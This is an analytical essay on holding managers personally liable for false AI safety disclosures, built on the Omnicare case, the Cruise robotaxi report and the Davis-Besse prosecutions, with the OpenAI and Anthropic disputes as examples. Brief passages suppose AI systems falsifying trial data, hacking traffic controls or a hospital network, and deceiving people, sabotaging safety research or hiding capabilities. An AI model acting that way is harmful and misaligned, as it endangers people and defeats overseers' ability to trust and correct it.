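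On 11 October, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote, "Prosecute CEOs when their products break the law". He and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026) reported that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

The economist Dean Baker thinks existing law may be enough. In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026), he writes that he does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI, and he looks instead to state prosecutors and civil suits. His examples include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, and one that falsifies clinical trial data so that a dangerous drug wins approval.

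### Harm and misstatement

Most of these proposals concern what an AI system does, not what its developer says about it. The table shows how each one would apply to a false transparency report that has led to no injury or damage.

| Proposal | What triggers liability | Would the false report be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsetis | Releasing a system despite known serious risks, neglecting safety staff, or hiding problems | Yes, if leaders hid a problem |
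| Hawley and Murphy | Hacking by an AI agent | No |
| Sanders | A product that breaks the law | No |
| Baker | Damage caused by an AI system | No |

Baker's clinical trial involves a falsehood, but the AI system produces it, and it is about a drug. Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, is also about harm. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

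Liability for harm can discourage the honesty that liability for misstatements encourages. Suppose a developer publishes an accurate system card reporting that its agent broke into other computers during testing. It releases the agent anyway, and the agent shuts down a hospital's network. The developer has made no misstatement, but the card is good evidence under the Hawley-Murphy bill that it knew what the agent could do. A second developer that left the result out would be harder to sue for the damage. A law that imposes liability for harm therefore needs to be paired with a ban on misstatements, or it favors the less honest company.

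A duty to prevent misstatements is also much easier for a manager to fulfil than a duty to prevent harm. Nobody can guarantee that a frontier model will never cause harm, but a manager can make sure that a statement about a test matches the test records.

### A duty to take reasonable steps

Combining the British models would give a fairly modest rule for AI. Each large frontier developer would name a senior manager for each required safety disclosure and file a short statement of that person's responsibilities. If the disclosure contained a material misstatement, the regulator could fine the manager or bar them from approving disclosures, but only if it proved that the manager had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the misstatement. The audits in Illinois already cover part of this by checking whether senior staff are responsible for the safety rules.

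In the running example, a named manager who had no procedure for comparing the report with the laboratory's letter would probably be liable, but one who required that comparison and was deceived by an engineer with a forged letter would not be. The rule would also remove the advantage that the chief executive gained by asking to hear only about problems that would stop a launch. If the chief executive were the named manager, that instruction would be evidence against them.

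The oldest objection is that it is unjust to punish people who did not knowingly do wrong. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in Dotterweich's case, wrote that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no evil intention. This is a strong argument against copying the American model, because a criminal record is a severe penalty for failing to notice a wrong version number. The argument is much weaker against a civil fine that requires proof of carelessness. Senior managers choose their jobs, are well paid for them and can demand the staff and records they need, so it seems fair to expect reasonable care in return. The rule would be unfair, though, if a company named a manager who had no power to delay publication.

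Industry also warns that personal liability could make companies too cautious. Frontier developers might lose good managers or delay useful products while lawyers check every line. The first worry led the NRC to leave careless individuals out of its rule. Limiting the duty to misstatements reduces the risk of delay, because a company can usually correct a sentence without delaying a model. Supporters also want some caution, and think company fines have not produced enough of it. A lawyer quoted by GRIP said that a board "nods off" when it hears about company fines but pays attention when the directors themselves could be fined or disqualified.

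British experience gives more support to the complaint about paperwork. Managers who may have to defend their conduct keep records of every meeting and delegation, whether or not this improves their decisions. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out the government's and regulators' shared aim of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements was before the House of Lords.

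After ten years, the government wants to keep personal responsibility but require far fewer forms. An AI law could start with the same approach, giving each named manager a single page of responsibilities and imposing no general duty to document every decision. It should also avoid Delaware's leniency toward boards whose committees exist but do not report. A manager should have to show that someone actually compared the disclosure's claims with the evidence, not just that a policy required it.

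## When a statement about AI safety counts as false

Under any of these rules, a regulator would first have to show that a safety disclosure was false or misleading. This is easy in the running example, because the laboratory tested either the released version or an earlier one. Other statements in the same transparency report are harder to check, such as the developer's statement that it considers the model's overall risk "low", which no test log can disprove.

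### Four kinds of statement

Safety disclosures contain four kinds of statement:

- Facts about what was done. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI stated that it was deploying the model with the same biological safeguards as other models in the GPT-5 family. Either those safeguards were running or they were not.
- Test results. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave scores for Model 2, which the company uses only internally. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.
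- Judgements of risk. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- Promises about the future. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prescribes safeguards that the company must put in place before it continues developing a model with critical hacking abilities, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026).

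These kinds of statement depend on one another. OpenAI's promise takes effect only once someone judges that a model has reached the critical level, and that judgement is based on test results and facts.

A judgement can therefore be wrong because a fact it relied on was wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" in February 2026, while the gap was still open, because it had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. In August it disclosed the gap and changed the February rating to "low". The original rating was based on incomplete information, but an honest writer could have made the same mistake.

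### Opinions

The leading U.S. case on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in the registration statement for a public share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused the company of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, arguing that the statement was false.

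The court held that an opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can create liability in three other ways:

1. The speaker did not sincerely hold it.
2. It contained a supporting fact that was untrue.
3. It left out facts about how the speaker had formed it, and a reasonable investor would have understood the opinion differently with those facts.

Justice Elena Kagan's example of the last of these was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume that the company had checked whether it was true. She added that a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts when more senior colleagues think the conduct is lawful.

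Suppose a developer writes that it believes its model gives no significant help to would-be makers of biological weapons. If the executive who approved the statement thought it did, the opinion was insincere. If nobody had tested the model on biology, or if the developer's own biologists had mostly concluded the opposite, the statement would probably be misleading even if the executive believed it. If one evaluator in ten disagreed, the developer could probably leave that out.

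An opinion can therefore mislead without being dishonest. Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability for misleading statements* stresses that investors suing under section 11 don't have to prove that the company didn't believe its own statement. That standard suits a claim for money against a company, but a law that punishes individuals only for deliberate deception would also require proof of what the person knew.

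The decision interprets a securities statute, so it does not bind a California court applying SB 53. It would still be a natural guide, because SB 53 also covers statements that are "false or misleading". BakerHostetler's *Omnicare and the "Reasonable Investor" Standard for Statements of Opinion* lists a sincere belief and a reasonable basis among the conditions that protect an opinion, and SB 53's good-faith exception uses almost the same test.

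### Half-truths, vague praise and materiality

A statement can be literally true and still mislead. Section 11 covers a registration statement that leaves out a material fact "necessary to make the statements therein not misleading" (Gibson Dunn, 2015). In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished such half-truths from pure silence, which does not breach the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. It compared a half-truth to a child admitting to having had dessert but not to having eaten the whole cake, and pure silence to a child saying nothing.

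AI developers can easily produce half-truths with test results. A developer might report that its model failed 95% of the questions in a virology test, without mentioning that it gave the model only one attempt at each. A determined user could try each question a hundred times. The 95% figure would match the test log but would mislead readers.

Vague praise usually doesn't count as false, because courts regard it as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on. Pao and colleagues write that courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance this way. The same paper advises companies to look out for words such as "all" and "every", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. "We monitor our models carefully" is hard to disprove, but "we monitor all internal use of our models" is false if one team's use went unmonitored.

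| Kind of statement | False if | Half-truth if | Too vague to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about what was done | It did not happen as described | It leaves out an important exception, such as safeguards that covered customers but not contractors | "We test our models thoroughly" |
| Test result | The figure differs from the records | The figure is right but the test conditions made it look better than it was | "The model performed well" |
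| Judgement of risk | The writer did not believe it, or a supporting fact was untrue | It hides that nobody tested the danger, or that most of the company's experts disagreed | "We are comfortable with the risk" |
| Promise | The company never meant to keep it | The company already knows of an obstacle that will probably stop it | "We will always act responsibly" |

A misstatement must also be material. In securities law, this means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size, so even a small chance of thousands of deaths could easily be material. Under section 1001, materiality depends on an official's decision rather than an investor's.

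California's law doesn't define the word "materially", so courts will have to decide whose decisions count. In the running example, the fact that the laboratory tested an earlier version is material if the released version might be more dangerous, but not if the two versions differ only in the colour of the chat window. A score of 62.8% misprinted as 62.6% would rarely matter, unless the developer's framework required extra safeguards above 62.7%. A mistaken judgement matters if a correct one would have changed what the regulator did. A broken promise to finish a review by Tuesday is trivial if the review finished on Wednesday, before anyone used the model.

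### The Cruise robotaxi

The Cruise case shows how a half-truth can be a crime. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a video call the morning after the accident, Cruise employees summarised it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but a technical fault stopped that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that had to describe events before, during and after the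 crash, but it left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, and a later report, filed 10 days after the accident, also omitted the dragging.

The omission was material because a car that drives off with a person underneath has a fault that could injure someone else, whereas a car that hits someone thrown in front of it may have had no time to stop. Sending the video did not make the written report accurate. Similarly, a developer that gave a regulator thousands of pages of test logs could still mislead it with a false two-page summary.

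The company's penalties were modest, with fines totaling just over $2.1 million. California suspended its permit to run driverless cars, and Cruise halted operations nationwide. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports a $112,500 fine from the California Public Utilities Commission over allegations that Cruise had covered up the incident. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years.

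No executive was a defendant in the criminal case. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned in November 2023, and Cruise dismissed nine other senior managers the following month. The prosecutors credited the company for ensuring that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Only the company had to pay the fine, although a government investigator said the agreement held Cruise "and its employees accountable".

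A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that staff had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that staff had expected the video to show what had happened without explanation. Cruise later accepted a charge that included intent. Its report to regulators was therefore clearly misleading, but no particular person had been proven dishonest.

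### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

In March 2025, the court in *Shamoon v. GM*, the investors' lawsuit over the crash, had to decide which of Cruise's public statements could support a claim. Pao and colleagues explain that executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". Cruise argued that the two descriptions meant the same thing, but the court treated them differently.

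The court disagreed. SAE International, an engineering body, defines a Level 4 car as one that can drive itself under set conditions without needing a person to take over. The court could compare Cruise's cars with that definition, so it let the claim about "Level 4" proceed. It dismissed the claim about "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have taken the phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

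AI safety has few definitions as widely accepted as Level 4. The nearest equivalents are the thresholds in each developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic stated in August that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. Saying that a model is below the threshold could therefore be true under the new wording but false under the old one. Anthropic disclosed both the change and the possible help. A developer that announced only that its model was "below our weapons threshold" would be much closer to telling a half-truth.

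Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer non-technical language in public, because courts are less likely to test it against a legal or industry definition. The advice is legally sensible but bad for readers, who learn more from "Level 4" than from "fully driverless".

### The Midas Project and OpenAI

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about the meaning of a promise OpenAI had made. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

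OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

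Calvin replied that the framework did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

An allegation that OpenAI broke its framework is separate from an allegation that someone made a false statement. Breaking the framework can lead to a fine in California even if nobody said anything untrue. A court could decide whether OpenAI broke the framework mostly by reading it, and might reasonably resolve an ambiguity against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

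The other is that OpenAI's claim to have complied was a misstatement. OpenAI's claim combines a disputed reading of the rule with a judgement about the model. OpenAI disclosed its reading and admitted that its tests were indirect, so readers could see the basis for its opinion and disagree. To show a deliberate falsehood, an investigator would need evidence that someone at OpenAI approved the claim while privately reading the rule as the Midas Project does, or while believing that the model had long-range autonomy. No public evidence shows this. It would be unfair to punish an employee personally for adopting one plausible reading of a badly written sentence.

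### METR and Anthropic's August risk report

The second dispute concerns a number that nobody can measure precisely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had already found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor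 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's own policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

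Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, responded publicly for the company, addressing METR's wider assessment rather than the wording of the August report. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

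Independent estimates support him on the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of METR's team thought progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

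A judgement can be understated or disputed without being a deliberate falsehood. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and nothing published suggests that its writers disbelieved it. METR has a better argument under the half-truth test. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might assume that the company was fairly sure, but the private version shows that it was not, and two was the figure at which its policy changed. A regulator could reasonably ask Anthropic to add the missing sentence, but punishing the writer would require proof that the writer left it out to mislead.

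Later events don't prove that the August statement was false either. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. The August report covered the period to 15 July.

### Statements that could bear personal liability

Facts about what was done are the best basis for personal liability, because honest people can usually agree on them. Test results are almost as suitable, provided the rule covers someone who reports the right number but deliberately hides the conditions that made it meaningless. Omissions have to count too, because a rule limited to invented facts would not cover Cruise's report.

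A judgement of risk is a poor basis for holding someone personally accountable unless it misrepresents what the person making it actually thought. An executive who wrote "the risk is low" after telling colleagues that it was high has lied about their own opinion. It is also false to write that "our experts consider the risk low" when most of them had said the opposite. Without such a contradiction, a regulator should treat an unconvincing judgement as a matter for the company, which can revise it, defend it or pay a fine if it was unreasonable.

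Breaking a promise is not enough for personal liability, because plans change for good reasons and the person who made the promise may have left. There are two exceptions. A person misstates the company's present intentions by making a promise on its behalf that they know it does not intend to keep. And once the date for keeping a promise has passed, "we applied the safeguards in our framework" is a factual claim about the past, which an investigator can check.

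A personal rule could therefore cover only knowingly false or misleading statements about tests, safeguards, compliance and what the company or its experts had concluded. It would apply to the false claim about the laboratory but not to sincere disagreements like those over GPT-5.3-Codex and the August risk report. Developers could still avoid the rule by publishing only opinions, unless the law also required them to publish the underlying facts, such as the exact model version, the number of attempts and the date of each test.

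## What the accused person must have known

A false transparency report may pass through several people who know different amounts about it, and each proposed rule would punish a different one. In an invented case, a frontier developer builds a filter to stop its new model from helping with biological weapons, and states in its transparency report that it tested the filter on the released model. The test actually used an earlier version of the model that was easier to control, so the difference is material.

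Three people dealt with the claim:

- An engineer ran the test, knew which version it had used and sent the manager a message about it. When the finished paragraph arrived for approval, the engineer approved it anyway to avoid delaying the launch.
- The manager wrote the paragraph. The engineer's message was in the manager's inbox, but the manager had not opened it.
- The chief executive read the whole report, had no reason to doubt the paragraph and signed.

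| Standard | Engineer | Manager | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knowing falsehood, as most federal criminal courts apply it | Liable, if the law covers people who cause someone else's false statement | Liable only if they suspected the truth and deliberately avoided it | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable | Liable only if they knew of a serious risk that the claim was false | Not liable |
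| Sarbanes-Oxley style certificate | Signed nothing | Signed nothing | Not liable |
| Responsible-officer liability | Probably not liable | Liable if they had the power to hold back or correct the report | Liable |

Only the engineer knew the claim was false, so the nuclear rule applies only to the engineer, who was also the only person to raise the problem. If the engineer had refused to approve the paragraph, nobody would be personally liable, even though the report would still be false.

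A law that forbids people to "knowingly make" a false statement covers neither an engineer who knows that a claim is false but does not publish it, nor a chief executive who publishes it without knowing that it is false. Federal prosecutors can close this gap with section 2 of title 18, which lets them charge someone who wilfully causes another person to do the forbidden act. A civil rule for AI would need similar wording.

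Under a recklessness rule, the manager's liability depends on why they did not open the message. Leaving it unread is reckless if they realised that it probably described a fault in the test, but only careless if they overlooked it.

The certificate applies only to the chief executive, who truthfully stated that the report was accurate to their knowledge. Section 906 also punishes only a signer who acted knowingly.

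Responsible-officer liability gives almost the opposite result to the nuclear rule. The chief executive's power to prevent the false claim is enough for liability under the reasoning in Park's case. The engineer knew the most but probably lacked the authority this kind of liability requires.

The manager is the hardest of the three to judge. In a real case involving a manager at a nuclear plant, a jury and an NRC licensing board reached opposite conclusions.

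### What Davis-Besse told the regulator

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is on Lake Erie near Toledo, Ohio. A federal appeals court described what happened there in an opinion that the NRC (2010) staff filed in the agency's own case against the manager, David Geisen.

The reactor's steel lid was 6.5 inches thick, and 69 nozzles carried control rods through it. Boric acid in the cooling water corrodes carbon steel and leaves deposits when it leaks. Staff could inspect the lid only during refuelling shutdowns every two years, by pushing a camera through 18 small holes around its edge.

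In 2001 staff at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. Such a crack could let a nozzle blow out of the lid and release the coolant. On 3 August the NRC asked the operators of plants at risk to describe their inspections over the previous four years and anything that had obstructed the view. It wanted the operators of high-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, to do a full inspection by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling in April 2002, because shutting it down early would be expensive.

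The company made its case in a series of letters and meetings. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of inspecting and cleaning the lid in 2000, wrote in a first draft that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles. Another engineer, Prasoon Goyal, doubted this because deposits had hidden so much of the lid. Siemaszko changed 95% to a "majority" and then, when a colleague asked what that meant, to 90%. Goyal still thought the final letter exaggerated how thorough the inspections had been, but he signed the internal approval sheet, much as the engineer does in the invented case.

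After the first letter failed to persuade the NRC, Geisen, who managed design engineering, became more involved. On 3 October he told the agency in a conference call that staff had inspected the whole lid and that deposits had obscured only five or six nozzles. For a meeting on 11 October, he prepared a slide claiming that videos from 1998 or 2000 showed every nozzle free of the suspicious deposits. On 17 October the company sent a table that Siemaszko had drawn up under Geisen's supervision, showing what each inspection had covered. At trial, the government's expert counted the nozzles visible on the videos and got much lower figures.

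| Inspection | Nozzles viewed, according to the company (out of 69) | Nozzles visible on the video, according to the expert | Nozzles visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure was the most important because the company's safety calculation depended on a proper inspection that year. The company assumed that the nozzles had been sound then, so no crack could have started before May 1996. It calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, and concluded that the plant could run safely until spring 2002.

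On 30 October the company sent photographs of the lid, with captions by Geisen calling them "representative". The photographs showed much less acid than the videos did. In early December the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

During that shutdown, workers found five cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a football. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a quarter to three-eighths of an inch thick. They found the cavity by chance, when a cracked nozzle moved. An NRC official told EHS Today (*Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*) that the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leakage.

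### Three prosecutions

FirstEnergy's subsidiary dismissed Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002, and the NRC fined the company $5.45 million (NRC, 2009). In January 2006 a grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the company's answers, under section 1001, the federal false-statements statute. Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors also offered Geisen an agreement, which would have required him to admit that he had knowingly caused false statements, but he refused it.

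Geisen and Cook stood trial together in October 2007. The jury acquitted Cook of all four charges and convicted Geisen on three of five. The judge sentenced Geisen to three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and barred him from nuclear work during his probation. Another jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008. He also received three years' probation, a $4,500 fine and a restriction on nuclear employment until February 2012.

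Geisen accepted that the statements were false but said he had relied on the specialists below him. Prosecutors pointed to documents he had handled. In 2000 Siemaszko had put a hold on restarting the reactor, and Geisen had lifted it, writing that staff would clean all the deposits off the lid before the restart, which they did not do. In June 2001 Geisen approved a memorandum describing how deposits had impeded the latest inspection, and Goyal sent him several emails about cleaning the lid. An NRC investigator also testified that Geisen had admitted watching the inspection videos in August 2001, but Geisen told the jury he had not reviewed them before writing his captions.

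This evidence was mostly circumstantial, and some of it was ambiguous. An NRC employee testified that when Geisen played parts of the 1996 and 1998 videos at a meeting, he skipped the worst sections. But the same witness recalled Geisen warning that the 2000 video looked even worse, which someone hiding the deposits would be unlikely to volunteer. The trial judge called the case close.

At the prosecutors' request, the judge also told the jury about deliberate ignorance, a doctrine that allows the law to treat a person who avoids confirming an obvious truth as if they knew it. To convict Geisen on this basis, the jurors had to be sure that he was aware of a high probability that the company's submissions were false or hid material facts. The judge warned them that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough.

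The appeals court thought that the evidence supported both this theory and actual knowledge. In his slide of 11 October, Geisen had vouched for every nozzle before Siemaszko finished his table. Geisen also wrote in a caption that staff had "verified" that a pile of acid was not active or wet. He wrote it from memory of a conversation in which, he said, Siemaszko had passed on information from somebody else.

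Geisen's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the instruction. In their reply brief, which the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published, they argued that the jury had heard a great deal about his negligence as a manager and might have convicted him for that. They added that a wish to help the employer financially could be found in virtually every case. The Department of Justice defended the instruction in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010), and the court declined to hear the appeal.

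### Why the licensing board disagreed

On 4 January 2006 the NRC had also barred Geisen from nuclear work for five years, with immediate effect. The NRC said its staff had concluded that he knew about the degraded state of the lid and the limits of the inspections. Geisen challenged the ban before a licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges.

After Geisen's conviction, the NRC's staff argued that the verdict had settled what he knew. Under collateral estoppel, a convicted person cannot deny, in a later civil case, any fact on which the conviction necessarily depended. The board's majority refused to apply this doctrine because the jury had returned a general verdict, without giving reasons. The jurors might have found that Geisen knew the statements were false, or only that he had deliberately avoided finding out. The staff had conceded that the nuclear rule did not cover deliberate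 ignorance.

The board therefore had to decide for itself whether Geisen knew, and in August 2009 a majority set the ban aside. The Commission upheld that decision a year later, six weeks after the appeals court had upheld his conviction. The NRC called the outcome an anomaly. A jury had convicted Geisen beyond reasonable doubt, but the agency could not prove its case under the lower standard of "more likely than not".

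The difference in rules may explain the different outcomes. If the jurors thought that Geisen had avoided learning the truth, both tribunals could have been right. But the jurors may have thought that he knew it, in which case the board disagreed with them about the facts. The appeals court did not decide which the jurors thought. It resolved every conflict in the testimony in the government's favour and held that a rational jury could have found actual knowledge, but it did not itself find that Geisen knew.

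The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) quotes a letter in which his employer told him that his performance had fallen below the company's expectations but that he had not engaged in deliberate misconduct. In the same decision, the board denied his request for more than $250,000 in legal fees, although he had won. It held that the law on fees did not cover his case and that the NRC's staff had been substantially justified in bringing it.

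An AI law could avoid at least part of this confusion by defining knowledge the same way for debarment and any related crime. Prosecutors could also ask the jury to state whether it found actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance. Even then, two tribunals could disagree about the evidence.

### The 2014 proposal on deliberate ignorance

The NRC's first draft of its misconduct rule might have covered the conduct that prosecutors alleged against Geisen. In that 1990 draft, which Evans circulated, careless disregard applied to anyone who "blinds himself or herself" to whether a violation has occurred. The NRC dropped careless disregard from the final rule.

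In February 2014 the NRC proposed restoring a narrow part of that coverage. It would have amended the rule in two places:

1. The ban on submitting false information would also have covered a person who believed there was a high probability that the information was incomplete or inaccurate, and who took deliberate action to remain ignorant of this.
2. "Deliberate misconduct" would also have included an act or omission by a person who believed there was a high probability that it would cause a violation, and who took deliberate action to avoid finding out.

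The wording followed *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), in which the Supreme Court distinguished deliberate ignorance from recklessness. A deliberately ignorant person takes steps to avoid learning the truth, which goes beyond disregarding a risk. Almost every federal appeals court accepts deliberate ignorance as a substitute for knowledge, but the D.C. Circuit has doubted that a person can act "knowingly" without actually knowing the facts.

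Three versions of the invented manager show what the change would have done.

| Why the message stayed unopened | Nuclear rule | 2014 proposal | Recklessness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager never noticed it among hundreds of others | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| The manager saw the subject line, "Filter test: wrong version?", suspected a problem and published without reading further | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
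| The manager saw the subject line, suspected a problem, deleted the message unread and told the engineer to send no more about it | Not liable, unless this persuades the tribunal that the manager really knew | Liable | Liable |

Five of the six commenters opposed the change, including the Nuclear Energy Institute and the NACDL. They argued that investigators would struggle to distinguish deliberate ignorance from carelessness, and that one awkward case in almost 25 years did not justify a new rule. The only supporter was James Lieberman, apparently the same NRC enforcement official whom the 1990 proposal listed as its contact. He thought the distinction was clear and asked the agency to publish worked examples.

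The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) announced that the Commission would not adopt the change, though it still thought that its definition was correct and that it had been right to consider the problem. The Commission expected the new standard to complicate investigations and to matter in few cases, because evidence that someone avoided the truth usually helps to prove that they knew it. Nuclear boards have continued to require actual knowledge. Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert* describes a case about alleged retaliation against an employee in which the majority, with one judge dissenting, asked what the manager actually knew, not what a reasonable person would have known.

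The Commission's reasons are weaker for AI. NRC investigators already had two standards of intent to apply and did not want a third, whereas an AI regulator would not yet have any. A rule limited to actual knowledge gives managers a reason to delete warnings unread. Under a broader rule, however, a tribunal might treat every unread message as deliberate avoidance.

Mosley and Wise (2008), writing for the law firm that defended Geisen, imagined a chief executive who received the relevant emails and a memorandum but denied knowing that a submission was false. They argued that courts should punish deliberate ignorance only when the person made "corrupt and intentional efforts" to avoid knowledge in order to have a legal defence. That seems too generous, because a manager who deletes a warning to protect a launch date misleads the public as surely as one who deletes it to prepare for a trial.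 The two-part test from 2014, with the examples Lieberman wanted, would protect people who had simply fallen behind on their email.

### Knowledge divided among many people

In a large company, a safety statement may be false without any one person knowing or even suspecting it. Suppose the engineer knows that the test used version 3 of the model but not which version the company will release. A colleague on the release team knows that it will be version 4 but has never heard of the test. The writer asks each of them a narrow question, gets an honest answer, and unknowingly produces a false transparency report.

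Something similar happened at Davis-Besse. Goyal had directed the 1996 inspection and reported afterwards that he could see only 50% or 60% of the lid. Geisen told Siemaszko to add that inspection to the table. Siemaszko never saw the lid that year, so he relied on what other people told him. The company then used the 1996 figures to argue that the plant was safe.

When the defendant is a company, courts sometimes combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts resist this when the law requires a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court rejected an instruction that would have let a jury find that a company had guilty knowledge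 by combining facts its employees knew innocently.

The method would be unfair to an individual, who cannot be dishonest about facts that only colleagues know. Geisen complained that the government had attributed to him all of his employer's knowledge and its motive for delay. The appeals court upheld his conviction, relying mainly on memoranda, emails and conversations that had reached him personally. An AI rule should also rely mainly on information that reached the accused person.

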